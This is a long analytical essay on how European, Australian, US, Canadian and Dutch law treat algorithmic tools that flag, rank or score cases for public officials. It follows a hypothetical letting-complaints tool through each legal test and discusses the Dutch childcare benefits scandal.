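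Lawyers and businesses disagreed during the consultation about how much a human signature should count. Gilbert + Tobin quote the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, as arguing that formal human involvement is relevant but "not determinative". It thought the test should be whether the system is a real factor in the decision. The Business Council of Australia replied, in effect, that organisations would have less reason to keep human reviewers if the same duty applied with or without them. The OAIC's exception for extensive oversight partly addresses both concerns, because it covers real review but not a signature alone. But the exception depends on supervision rather than influence, and an official can supervise a tool closely and still let it influence her a good deal.

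An organisation that breaches this duty can face a civil fine, but the duty is modest. The organisation must list the kinds of personal information its programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone and the kinds in which they play a substantial and direct part. It does not have to tell a particular person that a program scored her. It may leave confidential commercial information off the list, though Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) notes that the risk of attracting criticism is not a good enough reason for an omission.

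### Western Australia and the United States

Western Australia requires more of its own public bodies. Since 1 July 2026, state legislation has imposed duties on them where an automated system "materially assisted" a significant decision about someone. That is the case when the official relied on a preliminary step by the system and that step had a material bearing on the result. According to a submission to the OAIC by the state's privacy regulator (OIC WA, 2026), the public body must assess the risks of harm, bias and discrimination, plan how a human can intervene, evaluate the system periodically, and tell the person that it used the system.

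OIC WA takes a broad view of preliminary steps. The OAIC had asked about a fictional system that decides who sees a job advertisement. OIC WA replied that this could be a preliminary step in the wider decision about whom to employ, even though nobody has applied yet.

In the United States the threshold has risen. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that issues instructions to federal agencies, published draft rules which presumed that an AI tool needed extra safeguards if an agency used it to "control or meaningfully influence" the outcome of certain listed activities. Its final memorandum, issued in March 2024, defined AI that affects people's rights as AI whose output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which keeps "principal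 basis" as the test for what it calls high-impact AI. Human oversight of the decision does not by itself take a tool out of that category.

The word "principal" sets a high threshold. An official who weighs a risk score against bank records, a contract and the agent's own account may find that the score meaningfully influenced her, and perhaps that it was a key factor, but she could still deny that it was a principal basis for the fine. In keeping with this higher threshold, the duties are heavier than Australia's. An agency must test a high-impact tool before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it and offer people a way to appeal. If it cannot, it must stop using the tool or obtain a waiver.

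| Wording | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| "Draws strongly" (EU, Article 22 GDPR as read in SCHUFA) | An automated score plays a determining role in a decision that significantly affects someone | The score is itself a prohibited decision unless an exception applies; the person can ask about its logic |
| "Substantially and directly related" (Australia) | The program is a key factor in a significant decision and has a direct connection with it | The organisation must describe the practice in its privacy policy |
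| "Materially assisted" (Western Australia) | The official relies on an automated preliminary step that has a material bearing on a significant decision | The public body must assess and evaluate the system and notify the person |
| "Control or meaningfully influence" (US draft, 2023) | The tool has this effect on a listed activity | Agencies would have had to presume that safeguards applied; the final rules used narrower words |
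| "Principal basis" (US, in force) | The output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects | The agency must test, assess and monitor the tool and offer an appeal, or stop using it |

### One flagged complaint under each test

Suppose a tenant complains to the Lettings Authority that an agent, who trades under his own name, kept a deposit. The screening tool scores the complaint, based partly on earlier complaints about the agent, and flags it. An official opens the file because of the flag, obtains the bank records, hears both sides and fines the agent. Over the year, officials open all 1,000 flagged files and fine 300 agents.

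Under the SCHUFA test, the flag is probably not a decision to fine. Seven in ten flagged agents pay nothing, whereas in SCHUFA a poor credit score almost always led to a refusal. The answer changes if the tool also proposes outcomes and officials impose a fine in 290 of the 300 files where it proposes one. An Austrian judge would then ask what else the officials considered and how much weight they gave it, and would not accept that making the final decision was enough. If the proposals were decisive, the Authority would need legislation that authorised them and contained suitable safeguards.

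The Australian duty is easier to trigger. The OAIC's example of the triage formula suggests that a flag can be a key factor, and the fine plainly affects the agent's interests. The Authority's best argument would be that the flag was not "directly" related to the decision to fine him, because it led to an investigation, which then led to the fine. Gilbert + Tobin point out that it is unclear under the legislation what counts as a decision where a system only ranks or prioritises. If the duty applies, the agent could learn from the privacy policy that the Authority scores complaints, but nothing about his own score.

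In Western Australia the agent would have a good chance of hearing about it directly. The official relied on the flag in opening the file, and without the flag there would have been no fine. If choosing the audience for a job advertisement can be a preliminary step in hiring, flagging a complaint can surely be a preliminary step in fining an agent.

The American draft would probably have covered the flag, if fining agents was among the listed activities, because the flag had a meaningful influence on who paid. The test in the present memorandum is the principal basis for the fine, which here is what the bank records showed. If an official adopted the tool's proposal without doing much else, the memorandum would cover the proposal.

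The example shows that "influence" is ambiguous. The tool's flag influenced the outcome in the sense that, without it, the Authority would never have opened the agent's file and he would have kept his money. But the official did not rely on the flag when she weighed the evidence, and most of these wordings are mainly about reliance. Anyone who thinks a tool takes part whenever the outcome would have been different without it will find the SCHUFA and "principal basis" tests too narrow.

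The example also depends on the agent being an individual. Data protection and privacy laws protect individuals, so a letting company could not rely on Article 22 or either Australian law. Many regulators deal mainly with companies, which limits how far these tests can govern their use of AI. The American memorandum, however, does not depend on personal information.

### How much influence is enough

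The German text of the SCHUFA judgment uses forms of one word, *maßgeblich* (roughly "decisive"), where the English text refers both to a bank that "draws strongly" on a score and to a score with a "determining role". The English wording therefore suggests two thresholds, but German was the language of OQ's case. The phrase "almost all cases" comes from the Wiesbaden judges' finding about banks, and the Court of Justice did not say whether a lower share would have been enough. It also did not discuss good scores. A bank that refuses everyone with a poor score but examines everyone else carefully could fall under the judgment only for its refusals.

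The Austrian ruling suggests that a score can be decisive even for advisers who question it. That must be right up to a point, because someone can consider several factors and still nearly always reach the result the score suggested. But it gives authorities little guidance. If advisers kept 80% of jobseekers in the group that AMAS chose, one judge might call the score decisive, while another might say that advisers had overruled it for one person in five. The figure would not show which groups the advisers would have chosen without the score.

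A trusted colleague's memo can settle a case as surely as a score, so supporters of the influence view still have to explain why software should be treated differently from human advisers. The Court of Justice pointed to the particular risks of automated processing of personal data, including errors in the data and discriminatory effects. Software can also repeat a mistake across more cases. A colleague who misjudges agents with foreign names affects the files on her desk, while a model with the same fault affects all 10,000 complaints. An official can also ask a colleague, unlike a model, to explain what she meant. These are reasons to regulate influential software more strictly than influential colleagues, though they are weaker for a simple published formula than for a black-box model.

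### Applying the test before the tool is in use

A tool's influence depends on how officials use it, and an authority cannot observe this before the tool is in use. But authorities need to know their duties in advance. An American agency must test a high-impact tool before using it, and an Australian agency must decide what to put in its privacy policy.

The AMAS case shows that judges do not rule out assessing a tool's influence before officials have to use it. The data protection authority issued its ban more than four months before advisers had to use the system, and the Supreme Administrative Court asked for findings on how the service intended them to use the score. An authority's plans can reveal a good deal about a tool's likely influence. For example, an official who has ten minutes for each file, sees the proposed fine before the evidence, and must justify any departure from it in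 writing will probably follow the tool. OIC WA lists similar signs, including the official's authority, skills and available time, and whether she can understand and challenge the output. But when the OAIC asked for views on a fictional borderline case, OIC WA answered that it was difficult to assess without information about the degree of human involvement. An authority that is still choosing a tool often lacks this information too.

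Plans also go out of date. If the Lettings Authority lost half its staff, officials might start to adopt proposals they used to check, and a tool that was outside the rules in January could fall within them by June with no change to the software. Western Australia requires periodic evaluation, which deals with this provided the evaluators look at how officials behave as well as at the system's accuracy. Elsewhere an authority might never notice the change, particularly if it does not record when officials override the tool.

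An authority that wants certainty when it signs the contract would do better with a test based on facts it already has, such as the tool's purpose and what people stand to lose. Such a test might still leave some uncertainty, because the EU AI Act classifies many systems by purpose but makes an exception for some that do not materially influence decisions.

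## The view that the tool's purpose and stakes should settle the question

When a benefits office buys software to score claims for signs of fraud, it knows the software's purpose, and it knows that a claimant who wrongly loses her benefit may be unable to pay her rent. It does not yet know how often its officials will follow the score. On this view, the purpose and the stakes are enough to create duties. The office would have to test the software, assess its risks and train its staff before using it, and no claimant would have to prove that a score changed her case. Safety law similarly requires a manufacturer to show that a lift is safe before anybody rides in it.

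### Why Green would not rely on the official

Many laws let a public authority use a risky tool on condition that an official oversees it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this condition can do harm. He examined 41 documents that prescribe such oversight: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two disputed American risk assessment tools. The documents were based on the assumption that people could oversee such tools, but most of the research he reviewed suggested that people could not do so reliably.

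Green is mainly concerned that when lawmakers assume officials will catch a tool's mistakes, they accept tools too inaccurate or biased to decide cases alone, and nobody asks whether the authority should be using them at all. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's own sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green thinks this reasoning defeats itself, because there is no point in consulting a score that may never change a sentence, and a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

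Human oversight also affects who takes the blame. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the force disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the vendors chose to put the system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

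He would therefore require the authority to justify a tool in writing before adopting it for a high-stakes purpose. Some uses would be banned however accurate the tool was. For the rest, the authority would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the tool has proved in rigorous tests, with a higher standard where mistakes do more harm. It could not use an untrustworthy tool for a decision that depends on discretion, but it could rely mostly on a trustworthy one where fixed criteria settle the matter. In cases between these two, officials would decide alone unless research showed that the tool improved their decisions. The authority would have to test this in experiments, preferably with lay people first and then with officials, and keep monitoring afterwards. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts,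 has had a similar power over city departments' surveillance technology since 2018.

Green's argument is a good reason to examine tools before use, but a weaker reason to look at purpose alone. His experiments measure how officials respond to a tool, which is the influence that a test based on purpose was meant to avoid examining. The burden of proof would shift, because the Lettings Authority would have to show in advance that its officials and its tool work well together, whereas now an agent has to show after he is fined that they did not. Green also accepts evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants, so while an authority waits for approval of a good tool, its officials go on making mistakes that the tool might have prevented.

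### The uses on the EU's list

The EU AI Act uses the idea of purpose but little of the rest of Green's scheme. Apart from safety-related products such as medical devices, an AI system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The intended purpose is the use the system's provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. An authority that builds its own tool can therefore be a provider. The Act calls an authority that buys a tool and uses it a deployer.

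The list covers eight areas, and most of them concern public authorities at some point:

- In public benefits, it includes tools that judge whether somebody is eligible for essential benefits or services, or that help to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A separate entry covers tools that prioritise emergency calls and patients.
- In law enforcement, it includes lie detectors, tools that judge the reliability of evidence, tools that assess the risk that somebody will commit or suffer a crime, and profiling during criminal investigations.
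- In migration, it includes lie detectors, tools that assess the risk a traveller poses, tools that help to examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and tools that identify people.
- Other entries cover tools for school admissions and grading, recruitment, biometric identification, critical infrastructure, elections and help for judges.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the list. The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026, and its page for the guidelines does not offer a final version. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

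According to the European Commission, a tool stays on the high-risk list even if a human makes the final decision, because the human's involvement does not change what the tool is for. Article 14 of the Act makes human oversight one of the duties attached to high-risk systems. The GDPR takes nearly the opposite approach, since meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside its Article 22. Classifying tools by purpose also solves the influence view's timing problem, because the provider must classify the system before anyone uses it.

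### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts a tool on the list if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. A tool qualifies by meeting any one of four conditions, although the Commission wants providers to read them narrowly.

The first condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task. A system that scans visa files, sorts them into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates could qualify, but not if it also ranked the documents, hid some of them or labelled them as more or less useful.

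The second condition covers a system that improves the result of finished human work, for instance by pointing out a contradiction in a decision an official has already written. It does not cover a system that proposes a substantially different result, because that goes beyond improving the work.

A system can also qualify by detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. A benefits office might use one to find completed cases that officials treated differently from similar earlier ones. The system may prompt a second look, but a person has to review the case properly before anything changes.

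The last condition concerns preparatory tasks, but "preparatory" has a narrower meaning here than in administrative law, where it covers even a memo that recommends a fine. In the Commission's reading of the AI Act, finding the relevant legislation and internal guidelines for an official would be preparatory. Recommending an outcome in a particular case is not, because the recommendation plays "a decisive role". So the Lettings Authority could be right to call its tool's proposed fine preparatory in administrative law but wrong to call it that under the AI Act, if the Act listed such fines.

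A system that profiles people cannot be exempted under any of the four conditions. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as her reliability, health or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age alone is not necessarily profiling, but predicting from their age and travel history who will overstay a visa is. The rule also protects officials. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses a tool to check recruitment decisions for inconsistencies. That use could qualify for exemption, but the tool does not qualify because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

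The profiling rule removes the exemptions only for tools already on the list, so profiling people does not by itself make a tool high-risk.

### Flags, summaries and split systems

The Commission's examples show where it would draw the line in practice.

| Area | High-risk | Exempt or outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits | A tool flags benefit applications for possible fraud, and an official investigates | A tool suggests which official should handle an application |
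| Public benefits | A chatbot answers an official's legal questions about one person's claim | A chatbot gives an official facts from the file, such as the applicant's age |
| Migration | A tool ranks visa applicants by the risk that they will overstay | A tool forecasts migration flows from data that identify nobody |
| Law enforcement | A tool scores detained young suspects for their risk of reoffending | A tool checks that a probation officer has filled in every field of a form |
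| Law enforcement | A tool singles out potential suspects from witness descriptions and other personal data | A tool predicts where burglaries are likely without linking them to anyone |

The Commission treats a fraud flag as enough because it determines who faces scrutiny, delay or suspension, even though an official then takes over and decides whether there was any fraud. It does not ask how often flagged applicants lose their benefits, as one would under the SCHUFA test. It reasons similarly about tools that set the order in which people get social housing, home care or income support, since someone at the back of the queue may wait a long time for something she is entitled to.

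The Commission is more lenient with summaries. In its view, a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits is exempt, because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information before deciding. This seems to conflict with the principle that human involvement does not affect classification. The Commission tries to reconcile the two by saying that human involvement counts only as evidence that the tool's task is narrow or preparatory, and that a provider cannot gain the exemption just by requiring it. But telling the official to read the original does not make the summary any less selective. The faulty summaries in the Home Office's asylum pilot suggest that summarising is a less mechanical task than sorting files into folders.

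An asylum office in the EU with a similar tool might not get the same treatment. The Commission says that neutral interview summaries do not count as lie detection, but the separate entry on examining applications also covers earlier steps, including the analysis of interviews. A tool is high-risk if it highlights inconsistencies in an applicant's story or ranks the issues by priority, so the office would have to show that its summaries did neither.

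Providers might try to avoid the rules by dividing a tool into harmless-looking parts. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system calculates how often travellers on each route overstay, and a separate program with fixed rules applies those rates to named travellers and sends some for extra checks. Although the AI system identifies nobody and the second program is not AI, the Commission would judge them together and call the combination high-risk. A part can still be exempt if it is genuinely separate and does not feed into the examination of individual cases.

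### What an authority would have to do, and when

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, part of the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the legislators chose a fixed date and did not tie it to the completion of technical standards, so nobody should count on another delay. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* adds that the postponement did not change the underlying obligations.

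Those obligations fall on both the provider and the authority that uses the system. The provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The authority must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep the logs. Before first use, it must generally assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights, and it must register its use. It must also generally tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, and some of them can ask for an explanation. By contrast, the provider of an exempt tool only has to document why it is exempt and register it.

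The rules apply later to tools already in use. A high-risk system that an authority adopted before the application date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to the European Commission. A benefits office that installed a fraud-scoring tool in 2025 and did not change it could therefore use it on claimants for five years without meeting these duties.

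### Canada and Schleswig-Holstein

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of the person who decides, so a department cannot avoid it by keeping an official in charge. The Directive requires departments to assess how much harm a system could do, rather than listing sensitive uses. The assessment puts the system at one of four impact levels, and the duties grow with the level. This follows the stakes more closely than a list can, because a system for an unusual purpose is assessed too.

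But the Directive relies on human oversight where the stakes are highest. Green noted that the 2021 version required departments using high-risk systems to provide for human intervention during the process and leave the final decision to a person. He would object that this assumes the oversight works, which a department ought to prove. He found that Canada and other governments required advance assessments of a system's accuracy and fairness, but none required a test of how officials and the system work together.

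The word "assists" also needs a limit. The immigration department says Chinook only displays case data more conveniently. It is debatable whether such a tool assists an officer's judgement, and a department that would rather avoid an assessment can easily say that it does not.

Schleswig-Holstein, a state in northern Germany, has a law on the use of IT in its administration that distinguishes degrees of automation, which differ from Canada's impact levels. A fully automatic reminder to renew a library card is highly automated and almost harmless, while a score that an official merely consults in an asylum case is much less automated and could contribute to somebody's deportation. The degree of automation is useful for deciding what an official must still do herself, but it is a poor guide to how carefully an authority should test a tool unless the authority also considers what the decision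 is about.

### Regulators' tools that fall outside the list

The AI Act's list, which the Commission describes as exhaustive, contains little about regulators of firms. The law enforcement entries concern criminal offences, so they do not cover tools for the administrative work of tax and customs authorities. The Commission gives a customs tool that predicts which consignments break food safety rules as an example of a system outside the list. An AI tool that a French tax inspector uses to choose taxpayers for an ordinary audit is probably outside it too, however many audits result. Tax relief does not count as a public benefit, even when it helps people with little money.

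The Lettings Authority's tool is probably not high-risk when it ranks complaints, summarises files or proposes fines. A fine for keeping a deposit is normally an administrative penalty. The heading that mentions "access to self-employment" does not seem to cover licensing letting agents, because the uses listed there concern recruitment and the management of people at work. The tool does profile an agent who trades under his own name, since it uses earlier complaints to predict his behaviour, but this does not make it high-risk, because the profiling rule applies only to listed uses.

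The Commission says that administrative offences are excluded, but it does not explain what happens when an administrative penalty is so heavy that European judges would treat it as criminal. It notes that these judges consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as the country's own label. A regulator that imposes very large fines on individuals should therefore not assume that the exclusion applies.

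The list is narrower still because several entries cover only tools that evaluate "natural persons", not companies. Sole traders count as natural persons in principle, but in one of the Commission's examples, a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business is not covered because it uses only business data. Many regulators would have trouble applying that example to a one-person firm.

Much ordinary software also falls outside the Act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer how to produce its output. Many programs with fixed rules do not do this. An EU version of IPIC, the Home Office's rule-based immigration tool, might therefore fall outside the Act entirely, whatever its effect on the people at the top of its list. Canada's definition does not obviously make this distinction.

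The Commission says that a short list keeps the rules targeted and spares most systems unnecessary burdens. A needless garage inspection also usually does less harm than a wrongly refused asylum claim. But an agent who loses his licence loses his livelihood, which may be worse than losing one benefit payment. The Commission has to review the list every year, but it can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so adding ordinary inspection and licensing would probably require new legislation.

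### Who decides that a tool is exempt

The provider classifies its own system. It knows what it built, but a company that sells software to benefits offices would save a good deal of work by describing it as a summarising tool rather than an assessment tool. The Commission lists several safeguards. The provider must record which exemption applies and why the system does not profile anyone, and must register the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities, which check products for compliance, can demand the record, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The Commission also encourages public authorities to check the database for any tool they buy.

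These safeguards mostly take effect after a tool is in use. Green's proposal would require someone to approve the classification before then, but the rules do not. A claimant who suspects that an office is using a misclassified tool would have to persuade somebody else to investigate. The rules do not yet apply, so it is unknown how many providers will stretch the exemptions.

General-purpose chatbots are a harder case. A provider can say in its terms of service that nobody should use its chatbot to judge benefit claims, but the European Commission would not accept this if the provider's advertising and examples promote such uses. A system marketed as suitable for almost anything, without clear and consistent limits, also counts as intended for high-risk uses. An authority that turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for judging claims can itself acquire the provider's duties. But if an official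 quietly pastes a claimant's file into a chatbot that her employer has not approved, the authority may not know that it has a high-risk tool.

### How influence comes back

Article 6(3) of the AI Act brings back the argument about influence that the Act was supposed to make unnecessary. A system qualifies for exemption because it does not materially influence the outcome. The Commission says there is no separate test of risk beyond the four conditions, but it wants those conditions read in light of this phrase, and it repeatedly explains its examples by saying whether the tool materially influences a decision.

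The judges in SCHUFA, however, relied on how banks actually used a score, whereas the Commission predicts influence from the tool's design, including what it outputs and at what stage the official receives the output. The Commission counts lie detectors in migration as high-risk even when an official decides, because officials may rely on them too much. A claimant doesn't have to prove that this happened in her own interview. This removes the worst difficulty of the influence view, but it also treats some tools as influential when officials largely ignore them.

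The prediction can also be wrong in the other direction. Suppose a benefits office buys an exempt tool that summarises medical reports, on the understanding that officials will read the reports themselves. If most of them later stop, the tool's purpose on paper stays the same, and the provider's record is as accurate as when the provider wrote it. The office could argue that the tool is still exempt. The Commission would have good grounds to disagree, because the exemption assumed that officials must review the reports, but somebody would first have to find out that they had stopped reading them.

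## Whether choosing what officials see is itself a decision

When an official opens a file, supporters of all three views can point to something she did and argue about whether it was enough. Their views diverge on the files she never opens, because nothing more happens to those cases after the tool ranks them.

### The 9,000 complaints that nobody opens

Suppose that 500 of the Lettings Authority's 10,000 complaints concern real breaches. The screening tool picks 1,000 for officials to examine, including 350 of those 500.

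| | Breach | No breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and opened | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged, never opened | 150 | 8,850 | 9,000 |
| All complaints | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The tool is useful. If the Authority picked 1,000 complaints at random, it would expect to find about 50 breaches, and the tool finds seven times as many.

Even if officials review all 1,000 flagged files perfectly and close the cases of the 650 agents who did nothing wrong, 150 tenants with good complaints still get no help, because their files are among the 9,000 that were not flagged. The Authority penalises nobody unjustly, but it misses every breach in those files. Careless officials may also penalise some of the 650 unjustly and wrongly clear some of the other 350. The Authority's claim that an official decides every case is therefore true only of the cases it chose to examine.

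The two kinds of mistake also affect different people. An agent under investigation hears from the Authority, gives his side and can appeal against a fine. The tenant whose complaint ranked 1,001st hears nothing, or learns that the Authority has closed her case. Courts make people wait for a final decision before they challenge the preparatory steps, and she may never receive one.

On the final-decision view, there are two ways to describe what happened to her complaint. One is that nobody decided it, which means that the Authority disposed of 9,000 complaints without deciding any of them. The other, which is more plausible, is that whoever approved the tool and set the limit at 1,000 decided them all in advance. On that description the decision lies in the choice of tool, so an authority that accepts it should be able to give reasons for that choice. On the influence view, the tool's influence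 on the outcome of these complaints is about as large as it could be, because no official did anything between the ranking and the outcome.

### Why the records mislead

At the end of the year the Authority can report that 35% of flagged complaints turned out to be justified. It has no way of knowing that the tool missed 30% of the breaches, because officials find out whether a complaint is justified only when they open the file. The Authority's records would be the same whether the tool had missed 15 breaches or 1,500.

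The records can also hide unfairness. Suppose that 1,000 of the complaints come from tenants who write poor English, and that 50 of these concern breaches, the same 5% as among the rest. The tool learned from old files, in which officials had preferred well-written complaints, so it flags only 20 of the 1,000, of which 7 concern breaches. It flags 980 of the other 9,000, of which 343 concern breaches. The rate among flagged complaints is 35% in both groups, so anyone who compares only those files will see nothing wrong. But the tool has missed 43 of the 50 complaints in poor English that concern breaches.

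Retraining could make this worse. The Authority has recorded 7 breaches per 1,000 complaints written in poor English and about 38 per 1,000 other complaints. If it counts unopened files as having no breach and trains the next version on them, the tool will learn to treat poor English as a sign that the agent committed no breach.

The Authority can correct this by opening some unflagged files chosen at random. About one unflagged file in 60 contains a breach, so the Authority would find about five in a sample of 300 and estimate that it had missed about 150. That estimate would be rough, because five breaches in 300 files are compatible with a total from about 50 to about 350. The sample would also include only about 33 complaints in poor English, with one or two breaches among them. To discover the problem with that group, the Authority would have to sample it more heavily, so it would first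 have to suspect a problem there.

If officials can still open only 1,000 files, opening 300 at random means leaving 300 flagged files unopened, and at the average rate for flagged files those would have contained 105 breaches. The Authority can reduce this loss by dropping the flagged files with the lowest scores. It could also draw 100 files a year and combine three years' results, provided that the tool and the complaints stay much the same. Some tenants would lose help so that the Authority could learn about its tool, and that is hard to defend to them. But if it doesn't sample, it will go on ranking everybody's complaints without knowing how many justified ones the tool puts at the bottom.

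### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch benefits service, then part of the tax administration, used a tool called the risk classification model to estimate how likely an application for rent or childcare benefits was to contain errors. It ran the model every month from April 2013 to November 2019, before paying out the benefits. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model's developers compared past applications that the service had classed as correct or incorrect, so a new application scored higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. Several dozen risk factors could add points, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

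The service automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to an official. She could demand further evidence and label the applicant a fraudster, but she received no information about why the score was high. She therefore had a reason to look for faults but could not tell whether citizenship had been the deciding factor in the score.

Under the harsh rules she applied, a missing signature on a childcare contract could cost a family all its past and future benefits. If parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the service presumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them repay in instalments. Tens of thousands of parents and children suffered in the wider scandal, some families lost their homes, and the Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021. Amnesty International describes the model as a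 small but important part of the scandal.

The benefits service later studied how its officials had treated the people the model selected. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024) reports that the model picked nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, and that officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. The service compared 1,200 of these files with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that officials had been harsher on people the model selected. Officials telephoned people in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. Among childcare applicants who had not fully answered a request for information, they sent a reminder to 71 of 221 in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the other.

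This is fair evidence about the officials, and two outside professors checked the design and the results. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable, a weakness acknowledged in the study. The larger limit is that the service only compared people it had selected in different ways, and expressly did not examine whether the model was right to select anyone. If officials were equally strict with everyone whose file they opened, a family's main risk was having its file opened, and that risk was higher for non-citizens.

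The 60% to 70% figure also does not show that the model was accurate. It partly reflects how strictly officials applied the rules, and there is no matching figure for the applications the service approved automatically, some of which presumably also contained errors. Since the service paid benefits in advance and settled the final amount later, a family whose honest mistake went unnoticed could face a larger bill.

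Dienst Toeslagen also states that the model made no automated decisions about entitlement, because officials always made them by hand. Amnesty International's account of automatic approval seems to contradict this, unless the service meant only the applications that officials reviewed, which were a minority. The accounts differ more clearly on how selection affected payments. Amnesty International writes that payments stopped at once, whereas the service says that it delayed payment on new applications but kept paying existing benefits at the old rate until the check was over.

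In July 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that using nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the service abandoned the model for good. The regulator fined the tax administration in December 2021. An analysis in 2022 found that a second indicator, involving age and the citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

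### Whether a flag is a decision under EU data protection law

In April 2024 the Dutch government asked the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, about tools that pick tax returns and benefit applications for manual checks. The regulator's *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) reads "decision" in Article 22 of the GDPR broadly enough to cover any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. On this reading, picking a return for a manual check is a decision, and so is leaving it out. A model that marks 1% of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99% as low-risk.

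Article 22 applies only where a selection has legal or similarly significant effects, so it does not make every selection unlawful. The regulator thinks that a light, routine check that people can expect does not normally affect them significantly, even though it makes their mistakes more likely to be found. Effects can be significant if they last, recur or spread, for example when an authority automatically stores a risk score and shares it for other purposes. The authority would then need specific legislation.

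The regulator also places human involvement between the automated selection and its consequences. The official must be able to judge whether the selection was justified, so she must know how the process works and how it shapes the final decision. The childcare officials could not have judged this, because they saw a high score without reasons. The tax administration is still working on its tools. In December 2025, at the regulator's urgent request, it submitted a plan for testing them, which the regulator assessed in *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026).

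For tax, the regulator concluded that leaving a return out of manual checks has no significant effect on the taxpayer. The computer then sets the tax, which the regulator treated as a separate decision that Dutch legislation allows. This reasoning does not carry over to the Lettings Authority, because a taxpayer whose return nobody checks still gets an assessment and is usually glad to avoid the check, while a tenant whose complaint nobody opens gets nothing. If she has lost a deposit worth a month's rent or more, the effect on her is arguably significant, and the Authority may have made a solely automated decision about her by leaving her complaint unopened. She would have to persuade the regulator or a court that the tool's choice, as well as the agent, caused her loss.

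### A correct result from an unlawful selection

Selection can also harm the person selected. A Dutch taxpayer claimed deductions for alimony and healthcare costs in her 2014 return. The inspector asked for evidence, refused the alimony deduction and reduced the healthcare deduction. On appeal to the Hoge Raad, the Netherlands' Supreme Court, she argued for the first time that he had acted on an unlawful selection. Under a scheme called project 1043, a code on one return could lead the tax administration to select that person's returns for the next five years. Until early 2018, it stored the results in a fraud database that broke data protection rules.

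The Hoge Raad could not investigate this in its ruling of 10 December 2021, because it generally relies on the facts that lower courts have established. She lost, but the judges set out how such complaints should be treated. An inspector who finds an unjustified deduction may check the same person's other years, in principle even if the administration stored that person's data unlawfully. A breach of data protection rules does not reduce a tax bill that is correct in itself, so the taxpayer has to seek compensation elsewhere. *Geen correctie van aangifte als controle voortvloeit uit risicoselectie* (Van der Voort Maarschalk, 2021) prints the ruling with a commentary.

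The judges allowed one exception. If the selection rested on a criterion that violates a fundamental right, such as the ban on discrimination by origin, sexual orientation or religion, a court may conclude that the inspector cannot use anything the check revealed. The taxpayer then keeps a deduction she was not entitled to. Van der Voort Maarschalk, a tax lawyer, thinks the judges were too hesitant in saying only that this outcome was "not excluded". He would bar the use of the findings in principle whenever the selection was discriminatory.

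For most selections, then, the ruling supports the final-decision view, because a correct assessment stands however the administration came to look at the return. The exception shows that this view is incomplete. Suppose two letting agents have both kept a deposit, and the tool flags one of them because of his foreign name. His fine is correct on the evidence. He can still complain that the other agent escaped a fine because the Authority looked only for people like him, and no review of his own file would reveal that.

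To challenge his selection, a taxpayer would need to know why the tool flagged him. The judges helped somewhat. If a taxpayer gives reasons for thinking that the selection was discriminatory, the inspector must hand over the data that the taxpayer and the court need to assess the claim. But the taxpayer must already suspect discrimination. The Dutch taxpayer could hardly have raised the matter earlier, since the press began to report on the fraud database only in February 2020.

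### Reviewing matches and refusing to act

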